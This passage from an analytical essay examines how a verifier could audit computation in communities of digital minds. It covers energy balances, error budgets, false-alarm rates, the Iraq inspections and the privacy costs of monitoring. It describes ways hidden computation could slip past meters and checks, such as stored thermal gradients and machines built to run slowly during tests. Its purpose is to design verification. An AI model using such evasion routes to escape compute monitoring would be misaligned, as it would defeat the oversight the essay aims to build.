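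Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has no reason to wait before it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference within it. Sandberg and colleagues' argument does hold after that point, but even then a civilisation could do better for a while by trapping some of space's radiation in a container and using it as another tank. Bennett and colleagues also point out that computers lose energy to friction as well as to error correction, and that cooling something need not waste energy, because one can recover the work when it warms up again.

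The reply's reasoning is stronger, since the original argument assumes there is only one place to put entropy. But it means an energy account could miss some computation. If the two tanks stood inside a community's boundary, an ideal machine could run on them for millennia without electricity coming in or heat going out. To detect this, a verifier would have to notice that the tanks were slowly approaching the same temperature.

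Better technology gives a community a much stronger reason to save energy for later than cosmic cooling does. The 10 MWh that the example site put into its batteries in one day would run one of its processors, enough for one mind at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, for 1.6 years. If efficiency kept improving 1.6-fold a year, the same energy would run that mind for about 180 years after a decade in storage. At the Landauer limit, with one bit erased per operation, it would last 400 million years. Cosmic cooling gives no reason to wait, because the radiation of space cools by less than one part in ten million over 1,000 years, and a computer on Earth sheds its heat into air or water at around 300 kelvin.

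Batteries slowly lose their charge, but a tank of fuel or a reservoir behind a dam can keep most of its energy for years. The verifier should record such stores when the community fills them and keep checking them. It can't convert the stored energy into a fixed number of operations, because that number depends on the machines the community will own when it uses the energy.

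## What would a full audit of one community find, and what should follow a discrepancy?

Suppose the example site undergoes every check on the same day. The community declares 100,000 processors, of which 30,000 are off, 10,000 are on without declared work and 60,000 are running one declared program. Inspectors count the processors, read the meters, trace the cables and rerun a random sample of the program's records, and all the results match the declaration. The verifier still has to say how much undeclared computation these checks could have missed.

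### Combining the errors

Earlier calculations expressed the error of each check as a number of processors. The table shows where undeclared computation of that size could be, and how many minds it could run if each needs 10<sup>13</sup>, 10<sup>15</sup> or 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second:

| Check | What it could miss | Where | Minds at 10<sup>13</sup> | Minds at 10<sup>15</sup> | Minds at 10<sup>18</sup> |
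|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register, if 1% short | 1,000 processors | Unregistered machines, at the site or elsewhere | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Energy balance | About 700 processors | Unregistered machines at the site | 70,000 | 700 | Less than 1 |
| Power reading, most favourable assumptions | 5,900 processors' worth | Undeclared programs on declared processors | 590,000 | 5,900 | 5 |
| Power reading, fewest assumptions | 116,000 processors' worth | Undeclared programs on declared processors | 11.6 million | 116,000 | 116 |
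| None | 24,000 processors' worth | Inside the declared program | 2.4 million | 24,000 | 24 |

The figure in the last row is the size of the declared program, because no physical account can rule out that all its operations are used to run minds.

The verifier can't simply add these figures, because some of them count the same machines and because they are different kinds of figure. The 1,000 processors missing from the register could be anywhere, including the site, so they already include the 700 that the site's meter could miss. The 1,000 is an assumed shortfall, while the 700 is one standard error of the meter. By the plutonium plant's rule of 3.29 standard errors, inspectors could reliably detect no fewer than about 2,350 processors. The 116,000 is a worst case, in which the declared work fills 42 per cent of the site's capacity and every unknown is resolved in the cheat's favour.

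Limits on the same place do not add up either, because hidden work has to satisfy all of them. On the day of the audit, the work account leaves room for 92,000 processors' worth of undeclared programs on the declared processors. The power reading leaves room for 69,000, so the limit is 69,000. The verifier should add figures only for separate places. Including the 1,000 unregistered processors, the limit is about 70,000 processors' worth, or 70,000 minds at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, plus any minds inside the declared program. (Kimpson and colleagues assumed a perfect meter. An error of 0.5 MW would raise their limit by about 1,000.)

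A perfect register would lower the audit's total by only 1,000, and a perfect supply meter would lower it by about as much. A trusted reading of the processors' clock speed, which nobody can yet take reliably, would help far more, because the verifier could then learn the declared program's energy use by rerunning it. That would lower the worst case for the declared processors from 116,000 to 34,000, and the total to at most 35,000.

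Suppose the community has built its own processors and the verifier does not know how efficient they are. Inspectors can still count the processors and meter their power use, but cannot convert either figure into operations. If the 70,000 machines that are on draw 700 watts each, they use 49 MW. If they needed only 20 watts per mind, as a human brain does, that power would run 2.45 million minds, and the declared program would account for only 24,000 of them.

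The most useful improvement in this case would be to test a few randomly chosen machines in the verifier's own laboratory. If they proved only twice as efficient as the example processors, 49 MW could run at most 140,000 minds. But the makers could have programmed the machines to run slowly during tests, so the verifier would also have to examine the circuits.

### What a gap in the accounts proves

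None of these totals is evidence of cheating, because an honest community would get the same totals. A discrepancy is a mismatch between two figures that should agree, such as a register of 100,000 processors and a count of 99,960. The IAEA uses "discrepancy" for an inconsistency within an operator's records, or between the records and what inspectors observe. It uses "anomaly" for an unusual condition that might result from diversion, such as a refusal to let inspectors in, tampering with their equipment, or a significant difference in the inventory.

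Iraq's weapons accounts contained many discrepancies that inspectors could not resolve. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. The new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked the declarations. According to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), Iraq never declared everything, and it secretly destroyed large quantities of weapons.

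The inspectors had good reason to be suspicious. In 1991 Iraq said it had done only laboratory research on VX, a nerve agent. By 1995 UNSCOM had found evidence of a much larger programme, according to *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) by UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM in 1999. Iraq then declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX and admitted hiding parts of the work, but said it had destroyed all the VX in 1991. Hussein Kamal, a senior Iraqi general, also left the country in 1995, which led to the release of a large cache of documents. UNSCOM had to revise earlier favourable conclusions, which it had generally reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

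Several gaps remained in Iraq's account of its weapons in January 1999. A document inspectors found in 1998 indicated that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, so it might have had 6,000 more in 1991. Iraq also said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent. It argued that the agent would have decayed by then, but inspectors recovered a dozen mustard shells from a former storage site and found the contents still 94 to 97 per cent pure. Iraq claimed to have destroyed more than 1,000 bombs of another type, but inspectors could not account for about 500 of them because the remains were in such poor condition.

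In terms of the plutonium equation, nobody had verified the opening inventory (*PB*) or measured the material that left the stock (*Y*). UNSCOM warned that Iraq's failure to settle the most important gaps would "point to more ominous explanations" for other unverified parts of its declarations. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it had kept prohibited items or declare that it had met its obligations. UNSCOM objected that Iraq controlled the most basic information, so shifting the burden of proof would create a high risk of serious error. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* notes that Iraq kept saying it had destroyed its weapons but never gave an adequate account or proof.

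In February 2003 Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that a document suggested some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. According to the UN text of his speech, he warned against concluding that the agent existed but did not exclude the possibility. Many people had already concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March, and the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles. UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reports that Blix still had long lists of missing items in June. His inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes.

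The inspectors therefore exposed a real deception over VX, but left gaps that many people took as evidence of stockpiles that did not exist. By destroying weapons in secret, Iraq had also destroyed much of the evidence that could have cleared it. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, suggested that the inspectors' methods may have been unable to resolve some of the remaining uncertainties. Inspectors were more successful at checking what Iraq was doing while they were there. According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), their monitoring "essentially ensured" that Iraq did not revive its programmes during that time.

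A community that shredded 1,000 broken processors without a witness, or lost a month of meter readings, could end up in Iraq's position. It might find its innocence even harder to prove, because a finished computation leaves no physical remains like the warhead fragments that inspectors in Iraq could dig up and test for traces of nerve agent. The verifier could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance when to write off an old gap, for example after a new count balances and several years pass without other evidence. That would let some violators escape, but the alternative is to leave honest communities under suspicion indefinitely.

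### How many alarms are false?

Even without lost records, most alarms may be false if few communities cheat. Suppose that 1,000 communities take part, ten of them hide enough computation to set off an alarm 95 per cent of the time, and the test gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of honest communities. On average, one round of tests would produce 9.5 true alarms and 49.5 false ones, so an alarm would have only a 16 per cent chance of being true. If each violator hid just one standard deviation's worth of computation, the ten would set off an average of 2.6 alarms, and about 5 per cent of all alarms would be true.

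Frequent tests make false accusations more common. If measurement errors change independently from month to month, an honest community tested every month has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, which would put about 455 innocent communities under suspicion. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent per test would reduce the number of innocent communities under suspicion to about 110, but the chance of catching one of the larger violators in a single test would fall from 95 to 83 per cent.

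A better response to an alarm is to run another test. With a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, each independent alarm multiplies the odds of cheating by 95 ÷ 5 = 19:

| Independent alarms in a row | Chance that the community is cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 99% |

The second test has to be independent of the first. If the first alarm came from a badly calibrated meter, reading the same meter again will probably produce another false alarm. After an alarm in the energy account, inspectors would learn more from counting the processors or bringing a different meter.

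These percentages also depend on the share of communities that cheat, which nobody would know when such a regime began. If one community in ten cheated instead of one in 100, the chance of cheating after a single alarm would be 68 per cent. A verifier who assumed the wrong share could be far too lenient or far too harsh, even with good measurements.

### From a question to a shutdown

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with the verifier asking for an explanation. They cite arms control studies that found standing commissions useful for this, because experts from each side can settle misunderstandings before they become disputes. If the example site's heat meters show 20 MWh a day more than its electricity supply explains, the community might have forgotten to record a generator test.

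If the explanation is inadequate, the verifier investigates the suspicious area more intensively than would be practical everywhere. It might check more processors and records, or interview more staff. The nuclear equivalent is to retake a plant's physical inventory, which the IAEA describes as time-consuming and costly. The inconvenience also gives operators a reason to keep careful records.

The next step is to use methods that the agreement does not normally allow. A compliance test that usually gives only a yes or no could release more detail, and more people could examine the community's declarations, starting with its own employees. The verifier's staff might eventually read the programs themselves. Similarly, if a state's explanations are inadequate, the IAEA can consult the state about a special inspection, which may go beyond the places open to routine inspectors. During visits under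 the Additional Protocol, the state can request "managed access", which protects commercial secrets as long as inspectors can still do their work.

In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the community switch off some or all of its machines during the investigation. Baker and colleagues note that this would rule out a continuing violation on declared machines but could be very expensive. It would not affect machines the verifier doesn't know about. They also suggest partial penalties, or penalties imposed with some probability, so that nobody can build up a large violation from many small ones that are each too ambiguous to punish.

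A welfare floor complicates the timing and the shutdown. Any delay may prolong the mistreatment, and a fast mind could experience a lifetime during a month of correspondence. But switching everything off would stop the declared minds, and a sudden loss of power might destroy any mind whose state nobody had saved. The verifier could start by switching off the 10,000 processors that were on without declared work. This affects no declared mind and removes a possible hiding place while the two sides are still exchanging letters. If the community needs those processors ready for emergencies, it could agree on a smaller reserve beforehand.

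Cankaya warns that in any such procedure, a mismatch between a rerun and a record may come from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a mistake in the verifier's software. The checks lose much of their deterrent effect if a community can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons as an example of this danger.

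He assumes that a violator wants to stay hidden, so cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Excuses weaken that deterrent. If a violator has a 26 per cent chance of setting off an alarm but can pass off nine alarms in ten as malfunctions, the verifier has only a 2.6 per cent chance of detecting the violation and recognising it as one.

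Cankaya wants developers to test the system in advance and record which faults occur and why. He also wants both sides to agree on an investigation procedure that always ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. He does not say what the procedure should be, and asks readers who know about weapons inspections to suggest one.

Auditors can use known fault rates to rule out some excuses for a failed check. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. Rerunning 3,000 one-second records covers 50 minutes of one processor's time. The chance of such an error in that time is about one in 40 million if the processor contains one such device, or one in 400,000 if it contains 100. A community that blamed a stray bit flip for a failed check would therefore almost certainly be mistaken or lying.

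A software fault is a more plausible explanation for a discrepancy, but the verifier can test it by checking other communities that use the same chips and programs, since a fault in the verifier's own software should affect them too. If only one community shows the discrepancy, the verifier has a stronger reason to investigate that community, though an unusual program could still be an innocent cause.

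### What would honest communities give up?

Power and traffic records reveal much more than whether a community is complying. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) discusses a possible agreement between the United States and China to report large AI training runs. He warns that a series of summary reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and that outages could reveal how reliable a country's computers are. An analyst could combine the reports with satellite images and hiring records, or reanalyse stored data years later with better software. In a community of digital minds, hourly power readings might show how fast the population was growing, when its members slept, or that everything stopped on a religious holiday.

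Some of this exposure is avoidable. Daley argues for "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it could reveal. The inspected party should also be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Daley says it is conjecture whether anyone could achieve this against a hostile state. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data for only a few days if no discrepancy appears, but a community that deleted its records might be unable to clear itself later, as Iraq was. Cankaya's system of hashes is safer because the community keeps its own records.

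Daley thinks that better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. If people fear what others can infer from their data, they release less of it. The verifier is then less certain that they are complying and asks for more access, which increases their fear. Giving the verifier the powers that inspectors had in Iraq would not solve this, because the Security Council imposed those powers after a war. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the right to go anywhere at any time and inspect anything relevant is unlikely to be a model for future inspections. Communities that valued their independence would probably not grant it voluntarily.

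Communities would also come under pressure to use standard hardware. In the audit, machines of unknown design raised the number of possible minds from 70,000 to more than two million. Verification would be much easier if every community bought the same few machines. This pressure would discourage people from building reversible or analogue computers, or designing minds that run best on unusual hardware. It would also give chipmakers power over communities that want to run their own affairs. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that careless verification could hinder innovation and centralise power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

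Verification would cost small communities the most relative to the value of their hardware. Cankaya expects that states and companies will accept verification only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. That may be possible at a site with 100,000 processors, but a village with 20 would still need meters, taps and access to trusted computers for reruns. Several villages could share trusted computers, though each would then have to send its confidential data elsewhere.

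The best reason to accept the burden of a full audit is that a mistreated digital mind may be unable to leave, complain or contact anyone. Alexander's UniGov interferes with the colonies' treatment of children for a similar reason. At a 100 MW site, meters might protect tens of thousands of minds while revealing little about any one of them. In a home with one processor, similar meters might protect one mind at most and would expose a family's daily life. It seems reasonable to require full accounts at large sites, and in private homes only when there is specific evidence of mistreatment. This would leave minds in private homes with less protection, and whether that is acceptable is a moral question.

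The communities would also have to agree on how much uncertainty to tolerate at the large sites. Daley compares this with the early 1963 negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests, in which the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. He argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year still allowed underground tests.

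Opponents of a welfare floor could use the same uncertainty to block it. They could always describe one more hidden mind that the meters would miss, and demand either stricter monitoring than anyone would accept or no monitoring at all. For AI agreements, Daley recommends testing the monitoring methods together before positions become fixed, publishing the remaining uncertainty, and basing any later demand for access on tested evidence.
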